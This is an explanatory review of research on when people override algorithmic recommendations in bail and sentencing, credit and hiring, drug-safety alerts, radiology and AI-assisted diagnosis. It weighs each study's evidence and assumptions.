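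Most of this private information was on paper. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report described the charges and noted things the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or posed a threat to a witness. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though that charge did predict misconduct.

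The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points over the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Across all the judges, the additional people detained were mainly those the algorithm rated as low risk, and misconduct among those released barely changed. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests the judges hadn't learned anything lasting about risk.

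The weaker judges also required money bail about 10 percentage points more often, while the stronger ones were more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the weaker judges misjudged who could afford to pay. But if supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, the stronger judges' results partly reflect a better choice of conditions rather than better prediction. A court could get that part of the benefit by changing the conditions it offers, without improving prediction.

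Judges' backgrounds offer little help in identifying the stronger ones in advance. Experience, political party, gender, race and prior work as a prosecutor did not predict skill. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, with a standard error of 12 points. With this many traits tested, one such result could easily occur by chance, so it is not a good reason to distrust a particular judge.

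In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said that when deciding on money bail, they paid more attention to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race. Their answers fit the court records, but the sample is small and people don't always know what drives their decisions.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The same-rate comparison assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law in this city requires. But a judge might care much more about violent crime than about missed court dates, and so look unskilled on a measure that counts them equally. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct, and again with each offense weighted by its cost to society. In the weighted version, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. In separate analyses by defendants' race, age, education level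 and charge, the share was never below 74%.

Fairness doesn't seem to explain the results either. Among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm. But those judges tended to be the more accurate ones, so the others were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

These checks can't rule out every hidden motive. A judge might release risky defendants because they have young children, and in the data this would look like poor prediction. Those overrides would still be harmful under this city's law, but they wouldn't be mistakes about risk, so training the judge to predict better wouldn't change them.

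The other main assumption is that the trend across judges continues to 100% release. It doesn't have to continue very far, because the most lenient judges released more than 95% of all defendants and close to everyone with a low score. Angelova and colleagues also stopped the trend at the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone that judge detained. Even then, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

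The study is weaker in how it sorts decisions into "release" and "detain." It counts a defendant who can't pay money bail as detained, even if the judge expected payment. Some of the overrides toward detention may therefore be unintended. They still put low-risk people in jail, but the judge's mistake was about whether the defendant could pay.

The city's algorithm was also a simple points system. Angelova and colleagues built a machine-learning version from the same information and found that it would have lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points. That version outperformed 95% of judges.

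### Evidence from other places

The idea that algorithms could beat judges at bail decisions became prominent with *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used data from New York City and relied on the near-random assignment of judges who differ in leniency. According to *Man and machine*, they simulated releases based on a machine-learning model and found that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

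Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and detain low-risk people whose current charge was serious. Strict judges detained additional people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next-riskiest after those whom lenient judges detained. This study was a simulation, and the judges had never seen the model's predictions, so it shows that they made avoidable errors but not whether a recommendation would have prevented them. Angelova and colleagues show that many judges still make such errors when they have a recommendation in front of them.

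In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) re-examined the New York cases with a test that gives judges much more benefit of the doubt. They checked whether accurate predictions could explain each judge's decisions, allowing the judge any private information and any tolerance for missed court dates, even one that varied with facts such as the defendant's age.

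Suppose that 40% of the young defendants a judge released from one group missed court, while at most 25% of those the judge detained from another group would have missed court if released. No single tolerance for risk can explain both choices. Private information can't explain them either, because a judge who used it well would have detained riskier people than those released.

At least 20% of the 25 judges with the most cases failed this test, which means their predictions were clearly wrong. This is consistent with the 90% in the other city, because a judge can do worse than an algorithm and still pass. The test has to limit what judges may care about. If a judge's tolerance could vary with every fact about a defendant, it could justify any decision.

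The best evidence on the other side comes from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The judge saw the recommendation of a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in about half of 1,891 cases and decided without it in the rest. Randomization offers a different way to deal with missing outcomes. Nobody knows how many of the arrestees would have committed misconduct if released without cash bail, but the number should be about the same in both halves, so it cancels out when researchers compare the judge's error rates.

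Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often but did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the tool automatically would have led to significantly higher errors for missed court dates and violent crime than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for many people who would not have missed court or committed a violent crime without it.

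This is compatible with the finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm, because the two studies made different comparisons. When the Dane County judge could see the recommendations, the tool called for cash bail in about 35% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 26%. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations as they stood, so being too strict counted against the tool. Comparing them at the same rate of cash bail would have removed that difference and tested only whether the tool had ranked people correctly.

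Both results could be true of the same court. Judges might be worse than the algorithm at identifying risky people and still improve on its recommendations, because the recommendations call for detaining too many. In that case the court should first raise the risk cutoff for detention. After that, the judges' overrides may start to do more harm than good.

### Overrides and blame

A judge's decision to override also depends on who will take the blame if something goes wrong. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in Kentucky that makes this unusually easy to see. Judges there could already see whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk, but the risk scores stayed the same.

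Before the law, judges waived money bail in 32% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterward, they did so about 50% more often. Some of that increase came from a separate requirement in the law that judges consider the risk level, which most but not all already did. Accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people close to the high-risk cutoff.

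Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since Albright could observe the judges' decisions but not their motives. Some judges may have felt that they ought to follow the recommendation.

Elections also suggest that incentives matter. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that shortly before a competitive election, judges who were running became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterward, and misconduct hardly changed.

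A court that sees its override rate fall therefore can't conclude that its judges trust the algorithm more or that their decisions have improved, because the judges may just be more worried about bad press.

### Why sentencing is different

Bail suits this kind of research because the law gives judges a narrow aim that researchers can measure. At sentencing, by contrast, a judge may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime, and a risk score covers only that risk. A judge may think a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old but less to blame, and so give the 19-year-old a lighter sentence than the score suggests. If the 19-year-old then reoffends, that doesn't show the override was a mistake.

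Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied this problem in Virginia, which introduced a risk assessment in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Man and machine* reports that judges often overrode the assessment's recommendations, and that its influence shrank over time. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the recommendations consistently would have meant shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. The same assumption causes selection bias in studies of bail. If judges were good at choosing whom to imprison, the real increase in reoffending would have been larger than estimated.

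How to weigh less imprisonment against more reoffending depends on one's goals, and Virginia's legislature had partly settled that question by adopting the tool. The judges who overrode it may have disagreed with the legislature's choice, or had good reasons in particular cases.

Some overrides are easier to judge. Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status and employment all predicted that judges would be more lenient relative to the recommendation, and a judge could defend at least some of these factors as signs of lesser blame or better prospects. They also found that Black defendants got longer sentences relative to the recommendation. Unless that difference reflects some lawful consideration missing from the data, those overrides are wrong whether or not anyone reoffended.

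## Overrides of credit and hiring recommendations

A lender, like a bail judge, sees the results of only some of its decisions. When a loan officer approves an applicant the model would refuse (a *low-side override*), the lender later learns whether that person repays. When the officer refuses an applicant the model would approve (a *high-side override*), the lender never learns whether that person would have repaid.

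| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model would approve | Repayment seen | High-side override: repayment never seen |
| Model would refuse | Low-side override: repayment seen | Repayment never seen |

Low-side overrides are easy to judge too harshly. Suppose a loan earns $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses $4,000 if the borrower defaults, so it breaks even at a default rate of 20%. If the default rate is 8% for ordinary borrowers and 15% for those approved by override, the overrides look bad by comparison but still earn an average of $250 each. They are harmful only if the lender could have earned more by using the money elsewhere.

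High-side overrides, in which an officer rejects an applicant the model would approve, are hard to judge because the rejected applicant has no loan to repay. Lenders therefore can't use repayment data to distinguish an officer who spots fraud from one who turns away good customers out of prejudice.

Officers can also approve a loan but change its size, interest rate or length. The lender then sees how the borrower repaid on the officer's terms, but not how they would have repaid on the terms the model recommended.

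### A lender that brought its loan officers back

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small business owners. The company relied on loan officers until 2020, then on AI alone until mid-2023, when it brought officers back. A new cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and competition was pushing the company toward a broader range of customers.

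The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, along with a loan amount, interest rate and term. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. These interviews produce *soft information*, meaning facts and impressions that are hard to put in a database, such as whether a borrower's son would help repay the loan.

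The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, the officers set a credit limit of about 162,000 yuan where the AI recommended 127,000. They also charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2% and lent for 25 months instead of 17.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned 13,153 yuan per loan and that the AI's terms would have earned 12,109, so the officers raised profit by about 9%. Their average contribution was 0.2 percentage points of the amount lent, but the standard deviation was 6.2 points, and they reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

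The table shows how the officers' contribution differed between loans with and without each feature.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Notes are unusually long | 25% | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
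| Notes discuss business prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind the usual pace of approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Staff who took the application work in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 |
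| Officer decided during the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |

The first five features are signs of soft information and are each associated with a higher contribution. Personal ties, pressure to approve more loans, busy hours and holidays are associated with a lower one. Chen and colleagues treat the last two as signs of fatigue.

They argue that algorithm aversion explains the results for borrowers with other loans and for repeated document requests. One officer did say that officers with ten years' experience had better judgment than the model. But borrowers with several loans are complicated cases, and officers who found them difficult would produce the same pattern without distrusting the AI.

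The features do little to predict whether a particular override will help. Combined with the month, the borrower's industry and the officer's identity, they explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution.

In July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated officers. Half of the evaluation now depended on the number of loans they approved, and half on the default rate on their loans from the past 12 months. Soft information became more valuable after the change. For example, the gain associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points, and the loss associated with a shared home province shrank from 1.57 to 0.31 points.

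Other problems got worse. The loss when officers were behind on approvals grew from 0.60 to 0.94 points, and the loss during busy hours rose from zero to 0.60. The losses linked to algorithm aversion also grew, perhaps because officers who were accountable for defaults trusted their own judgment more. The company also separated its approval and sales departments around the same time, so the new pay rules may not have caused all of these changes.

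### How solid is the officers' 9% gain?

Nobody observed what the AI's terms would have earned, so the 9% depends on assumptions. One is that a borrower with a smaller credit limit would have borrowed proportionally less. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%, of which the borrower took 100,000. Chen and colleagues assume the borrower would have taken only 50,000 under the AI's limit, which gives a profit of 3,491 yuan on the AI's terms, compared with 5,933 on the officer's.

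But the borrower could have taken the full 100,000 under the AI's limit. The AI's higher rate would then have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the override would have lost about 1,000 yuan instead of gaining 2,400.

Across all the loans, the amount people borrowed rose almost in step with their limit. This only weakly supports the assumption, because officers may give higher limits to people who want to borrow more. When the researchers instead assumed that borrowers would take the same amount whenever the AI's limit allowed it, most of the differences in the table became much smaller.

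In comments on the paper, Liu (2026) objects most strongly to another assumption, that each borrower would have been equally likely to default under the AI's terms. If an officer's larger loan pushes a borrower into default, the calculation assigns the same default to the AI's smaller loan, which hides some of the most harmful overrides. The assumption could also understate the benefit of some overrides, since the AI's higher interest rates might have caused defaults that the officers' lower rates prevented. The researchers got similar results after excluding loans that defaulted, but that also excludes the cases Liu is worried about.

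The study also can't show whether the AI was right to refuse the 61%. For those loans, the researchers assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate, but they still use the repayment record of the borrower whom the AI refused. The comparison therefore mostly tests the officers' terms and provides little evidence about their choice of borrowers.

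High-side overrides, where an officer refuses someone the AI approves, are missing from the data because privacy law prevents the company from keeping records on rejected applicants. The company told the researchers that such overrides are rare. Liu suggests checking this with simple counts. If officers refuse fewer than 5% of the applicants the AI approves, the gap hardly matters, but at 20% to 30% the findings would need much stronger caveats.

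The gap probably makes soft information in particular look more reliable than it is. Officers who hear good news in an interview approve the loan, and its outcome enters the data. Officers who hear bad news may refuse the loan, and nobody can check whether they were right.

### Two experiments

Randomized experiments avoid some of these problems. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company that supplies credit scores and recommended credit limits to businesses that let customers pay later. They randomly gave half of 428 such lenders a slider for adjusting the recommended limit and told them to use it to reflect their expertise and private information.

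The lenders with the slider moved further from the recommendations. Over the next two months, their late payments fell by 13% more than those of the other lenders. Their total lending stayed about the same, so this improvement probably came from better decisions about which customers to trust. The Chinese study could not establish this.

The benefit was concentrated among private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with accounts. It made payment worse among customers that several lenders were competing for. Lenders with the slider also saw a much larger rise in orders, so they may have accepted more risk in return for sales.

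The experiment compares lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, so it does not test overrides against following the model automatically. *Technology is changing lending*, a commentary on the study, points out that lenders without the slider could also depart from the recommendation. Part of the effect may have come from the prompt to think about what the model was missing. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

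*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a large American car-loan company that randomly assigned each application to either human underwriters or an automated system. The automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable and defaulted 6.8% less often. The humans and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on riskier and more complex ones. This is evidence against the common policy of automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to people.

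Incentives explain part of the gap. The company required a higher interest rate when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, which made its offer less attractive to the dealer. Slides by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) show that human underwriters approved more loans just below that line, and that these loans were riskier. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate about 8 percentage points lower. According to Indarte (2021), who discussed the paper, the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay tied to how their loans performed. Indarte also asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate, in which case poor incentives could explain the result for those loans too.

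The underwriters may also have struggled with the amount of data. Liu earlier compared officers at another Chinese small-business lender with a machine-learning rule. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the officers did worse because they used fewer of the recorded facts and gave too much weight to striking ones.

Neither comparison measures overrides directly, because the people and the machines decided separately. The car-loan experiment shows that this lender was right to prefer its automated system to its underwriters. It doesn't show whether underwriters who saw the system's recommendations could have improved a few of them.

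### Sales targets and easy exceptions

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes the clearest evidence on loan officers' pay, a 2005 pilot at a large American bank. In one region, the bank cut fixed salaries by 20% for about half its small-business loan officers and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollars they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on speed.

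The bank hoped officers would find new customers, but the number of applications did not rise. Instead, officers approved 31% more loans and made them 15% larger. The loans looked as safe on paper as before, but defaults rose by 24%. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers had started ignoring unfavorable soft information.

The bank's risk staff already monitored local overrides closely, and officers lost the bonus if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. A lender that checks only whether approved borrowers have good scores would miss this problem, because the officers ignored information that the scores did not include.

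Reynal-Querol and Montalvo (2020), in *Gender and Credit Risk*, studied about 380,000 applications for mortgages and personal loans at several Spanish institutions that later merged. Loan officers were supposed to approve a loan against the system's advice only in exceptional cases. But from 2002 to 2008, in the run-up to the financial crisis, they approved around 80% of the loans it recommended refusing.

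Officers had to give a reason for each override, which the bank sorted into 34 categories. The most common, at 37%, was that the applicant might bring the bank more business. Another 21% cited a good credit history with the bank, which the risk score most likely already included. Requiring a reason did little to keep overrides rare when the bank accepted such broad ones.

Female loan officers refused 35% of the applicants the system recommended refusing, while male officers refused 19%. Their applicants had almost identical risk scores, but the women's loans had a delinquency rate about 15% lower. Reynal-Querol and Montalvo attribute most of the difference in delinquency among loans approved against the system's advice to women's lower approval rate. Women who overrode the system also chose somewhat better borrowers.

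Following the recommendations probably doesn't fully explain why women officers' loans did better. Their loans also did slightly better among applicants the system favored, nearly all of whom both men and women approved. The bank did not assign officers at random, so the men and women could have differed in other ways. But in 2008 the bank banned approvals against a negative recommendation, and the gap between men's and women's delinquency rates then largely disappeared, which fits the idea that overrides had caused much of it.

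Many of these overrides were probably harmful. The overridden loans had a high delinquency rate, and these banks set interest rates with almost no regard to risk, so riskier borrowers did not pay more to make up for the extra defaults. The delinquency rate alone doesn't prove that the loans lost money.

Monitoring can still help if officers expect someone to compare their decisions with the score. Paravisini and Schoar (2012), in *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, studied a bank that randomly introduced scores to the committees that decided on small-business loans. The committees worked harder on difficult applications and got more done, even when they had not seen a score but expected one later.

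### Managers who overruled a job test

Employers, like lenders, never see how a rejected applicant would have performed. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a way around this problem in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). They studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skill service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The main outcome was how long new employees stayed, because turnover in these jobs is high and expensive.

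Introducing the test made employees stay about 15% longer. To study overrides, the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool went unhired. They then compared managers who had similar applicant pools but made exceptions at different rates.

Managers who made more exceptions ended up with employees who left sooner. If the managers had made those exceptions because they had useful private information, their employees should have stayed at least as long as other managers' employees. The comparison doesn't require knowing how rejected applicants would have done, because it uses the average result of everyone each manager hired. Like the same-rate comparison for judges, it measures who chose better from a similar pool.

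The researchers also found that green applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired later stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. This comparison tests the override more directly, although green applicants who were still available later may not be typical of all those passed over.

The companies didn't randomly assign how many exceptions each manager made. A manager at an unpleasant workplace might make more exceptions because applicants rated green turn down the job, and employees there might also quit sooner. The researchers adjusted for differences between locations, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. A manager might also accept higher turnover to get more productive employees, but the available productivity data showed no sign of such a benefit.

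The study gives good reason to think these managers made too many exceptions. It does not show that they should have made none, because a manager whose exceptions do harm on average may still make a few very good ones.

### Why the answer in credit is more mixed than in bail

Loan officers often have more information about applicants than bail judges have about defendants. The officers in China had half an hour with each applicant, while the judges in the main bail study had a written report and a hearing of less than five minutes. Businesses that sell to the same customer every month may know even more about that customer.

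Lenders also care about outcomes other than late payment. A model can correctly estimate a customer's risk of paying late, but the customer may still be worth having because of future orders. Some overrides that look like bad predictions are therefore good business decisions, although "future business" was also the excuse the Spanish officers used most often.

The studies also address different questions. The main bail study compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, whereas the Chinese officers lent more than the AI recommended. The difference in loan size explained more than a third of the variation in the officers' contribution, far more than differences in interest rate or term did. If the AI's limits were simply too low, the company could get some of that gain by raising them for everyone, without officers judging individual borrowers.

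Many loan officers are paid to approve loans, which gives them a reason to override recommendations to reject. Judges have their own pressures, but their pay doesn't depend on how many defendants they release.

### Where a lender should start

A lender with no data on its own overrides should not assume they are all good or all bad. Overrides are most likely to help on loans to borrowers with thin records, where the officer has learned a specific fact that someone else can check. The lender should be skeptical when the officer knows the borrower personally, is behind on a sales target, or cites only the hope of future business. It should also be wary of sending every complex case to a person, given the results in car lending.

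The lender should record the model's recommendation, the officer's decision and the reason for every application, including refusals where the law allows. It can then compare low-side overrides with loans that the model only just approved, which are a fairer benchmark than its average loan. For high-side overrides, it can at least count how often each officer refuses applicants the model would approve. An officer who refuses them much more often than colleagues with similar applicants warrants a closer look, even though nobody yet knows whether those refusals were wrong.

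Soft information may also lose value if applicants can fabricate it. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* found that when borrowers used ChatGPT to write loan applications, the text conveyed less soft information and lenders allocated credit less well. A persuasive letter is now a weaker reason to overrule a model than a fact the officer has confirmed.

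## Overrides in medicine

Doctors receive some computer recommendations that are nearly always wrong and others that are usually right. Prescribing software produces many crude warnings, which doctors often have good reason to dismiss. AI systems, however, now diagnose many written cases more accurately than most doctors. A doctor who trusts their own judgment over a computer's recommendation may therefore help patients when dismissing a prescribing warning but harm them when rejecting an AI diagnosis.

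The patient's outcome is a poor test of a single override. A patient can take two drugs that interact dangerously and come to no harm, and a patient with the wrong diagnosis may still recover. Researchers therefore often rely on *adjudication*, in which independent experts later judge whether the recommendation or the override was right. Their verdicts depend on what the patient's records contain and what the experts accept as a good reason for an override.

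### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against simple rules about doses, allergies, age, kidney function and other drugs. If the order breaks a rule, an alert suggests changing it. The doctor can override the alert by keeping the order as it was.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse used patients' records to judge whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor responded well. The table leaves out six irrelevant alerts for which the reviewers couldn't judge the response.

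| | Alert was relevant | Alert was irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed it | Correct acceptance: 13 | Missed override: 8 |
| Doctor overrode it | Harmful override: 15 | Helpful override: 340 |

Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7%) were relevant. Doctors overrode 355 alerts (93%), and 340 of those overrides (96%) were right. The high override rate mostly reflects bad alerts, though it would be alarming if the recommendations had been good.

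The doctors followed 46% of the relevant alerts and about 2% of the irrelevant ones, so they could partly tell them apart. But a doctor who ignored every alert would have responded correctly in 354 cases, one more than the real doctors did. That count treats all errors as equal, though, and ignoring a warning about a dangerous dose is usually worse than changing an order unnecessarily.

Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, so the hospital's other alerts may have been better. Judging whether a doctor had responded well was also difficult. The reviewers' agreement on this was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

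The hospital's computer logs recorded doctors as following 182 of the 382 alerts, but the reviewers found that doctors had often deleted an order and entered the same one again within 48 hours. At most 27 of the alerts changed what the doctor prescribed.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for alerts about interactions between two drugs.

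Studies in similar settings can differ widely on how often overrides are appropriate. In one intensive-care study in the review, experts judged 82% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate, and in another they judged none appropriate. Different patients and software may explain part of that gap, but each study also developed its own criteria. Experts within a study usually agreed closely, which shows that they applied its criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were right.

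In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied drug-interaction alerts at primary-care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, where staff had already removed many unhelpful alerts. The alerts in the study warned of interactions likely to cause serious injury, and doctors overrode 60% of them. One common reason doctors gave was that they would monitor the patient, so the researchers checked whether they did.

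Slight and colleagues reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, or 496 in total. They judged 338 (68%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and dangerous heart rhythms.

The 68% figure makes the overrides look safer than they were. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but the records showed monitoring in only 43 (36%). Across all types of reason, prescribers took the intended action in 214 cases, so only 43% of the 496 overrides were both reasonable when made and followed up. The sample contains only the heaviest overriders, so their colleagues may well have done better.

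Five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues examined whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients, and all five found that harmful drug effects were more common with such overrides. Three of the five were intensive-care studies by Wong and colleagues. None was a randomized experiment, so other differences between patients could explain part of the link. For example, patients who take many drugs trigger more alerts and are more likely to have side effects. An expert who knows that a patient was harmed may also be more likely to judge the override inappropriate. Still, the five studies agree, and it would be surprising if ignoring valid warnings did no harm.

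A hospital with a high override rate should examine its alerts before blaming its doctors. Telling the doctors in Seoul to override less would have made their decisions worse unless they could also tell which alerts mattered. Poly and colleagues suggest first examining the alerts that doctors usually override for good reasons, such as allergy and duplicate-drug alerts. Removing the irrelevant ones would save doctors time and might make them take the rest more seriously.

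### Radiologists and a stronger AI

Reading chest X-rays is a very different case, because the AI's predictions are good. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues tested this with 227 radiologists. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes the results as presented by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team worked on the study. The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a disease above patients without it, and its typical error was smaller than that of 90% of them.

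The radiologists were no more accurate on average when they were given the AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of them, so a typical radiologist would have done better by adopting its predictions.

Rajpurkar attributes the result to *automation neglect*, giving an AI's output less weight than it deserves. This can do as much damage as an override, even if the radiologist never openly rejects the output. For example, a radiologist might put the chance of pneumonia at 20%, see that the AI puts it at 90%, and settle on 40%, less than a third of the way to the AI's estimate.

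The AI's advice helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist was unsure. When the AI was uncertain, its predictions made radiologists less accurate. Neglect of the AI's advice doesn't explain that drop in accuracy. Perhaps the uncertain predictions made radiologists doubt their own correct judgments.

An average effect of zero can hide differences that a hospital could use. Suppose the AI's predictions raise radiologists' accuracy by three points on half of all X-rays and lower it by three on the other half. The average effect is zero, but showing the predictions only for the first half would raise overall accuracy by 1.5 points. Rajpurkar proposes a similar approach, in which the AI would read the cases it is confident about and radiologists would read the rest, seeing its prediction only when they were unsure.

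The effect of AI help also varies between radiologists. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes research in which AI help improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. A hospital can't assume that its radiologists will respond like the average one, so it needs to test them.

### Diagnosing written cases

The idea that doctors might make a good AI worse became widely known in 2024, after a trial by Goh and colleagues. In the trial, described in Stanford HAI's *Can AI improve medical diagnostic accuracy?*, doctors spent an hour on up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference materials, and some could also use ChatGPT. According to UVA Health's *Surprise findings about how AI affects doctors' diagnoses*, doctors scored about the same with ChatGPT (76.3%) as without it (73.7%),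 while ChatGPT alone scored more than 92%.

In *Doctors don't do better at diagnosing health problems with AI assistance* (HealthDay, 2024), Andrew Parsons, who worked on the trial, said that adding a doctor "actually reduced diagnostic accuracy." Accuracy was lower than with the AI alone, but this doesn't show that the doctors rejected correct answers from the AI. The researchers suggested that many doctors lacked skill and experience in prompting. If so, some may never have received an answer as good as the AI could give.

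*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, deals with this problem by giving doctors a better way to use the AI. It gave 70 doctors the same cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI each analyzed the case, and the AI then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticized each proposed diagnosis. One group saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and the other answered first.

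| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answers, and counts only their first answers. For the AI alone, the table gives the mean score, while the paper's abstract gives 90%, which is close to the AI's median score of 89.5%.

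The doctors clearly did better with the AI than without it. It is much less certain that they did worse with it than the AI did alone, because the difference was not statistically significant and the AI's score rests on only 30 answers, five for each case. The trial is therefore weak evidence that doctors make an AI's answers worse, and it gives no sign that they improve them.

Everett and colleagues also compared the answers that doctors in the second group gave before and after they saw the AI's. On the final diagnosis and next steps, worth up to four points per case, the score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The increases totaled 102 points and the decreases 13. This comparison measures how much the AI helped the doctors. To measure whether the doctors' overrides helped, one would need to compare their final answers with the AI's answer to the same case.

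The doctor's answer also affected the AI's. When the AI analyzed a case first, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of the cases checked. When the doctor answered first and pasted that answer into the system, the figure was 48%, even though the AI had instructions to disregard it. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may get back their own opinion and become more confident in it. To get a useful check, the doctor should withhold their answer until the AI has produced its own.

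The trial took place in December 2024 and January 2025, and AI models have become much stronger since then. As the first section explains, a reviewer who is about as good as one model can make a better model's outputs worse. The trial's reassuring result may therefore not apply to current systems.

### Counting doctors' changes in real visits

The closest thing to a count of harmful overrides in diagnosis and treatment comes from *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), which studied visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online urgent-care clinic. Patients first answered an AI system's questions in a chat. When the AI was confident enough, it gave the doctor recommendations for diagnosis and treatment before the video visit.

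Shahriar's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes a study of 461 visits. The doctor and the AI agreed completely in 262 of them and differed in at least one way in the other 199. Experienced doctors then rated both sets of recommendations. In 111 of the 199 visits, they found at least one side's advice inadequate or potentially harmful. The doctor's advice was the worse of the two in 71 of these visits and the AI's in 40.

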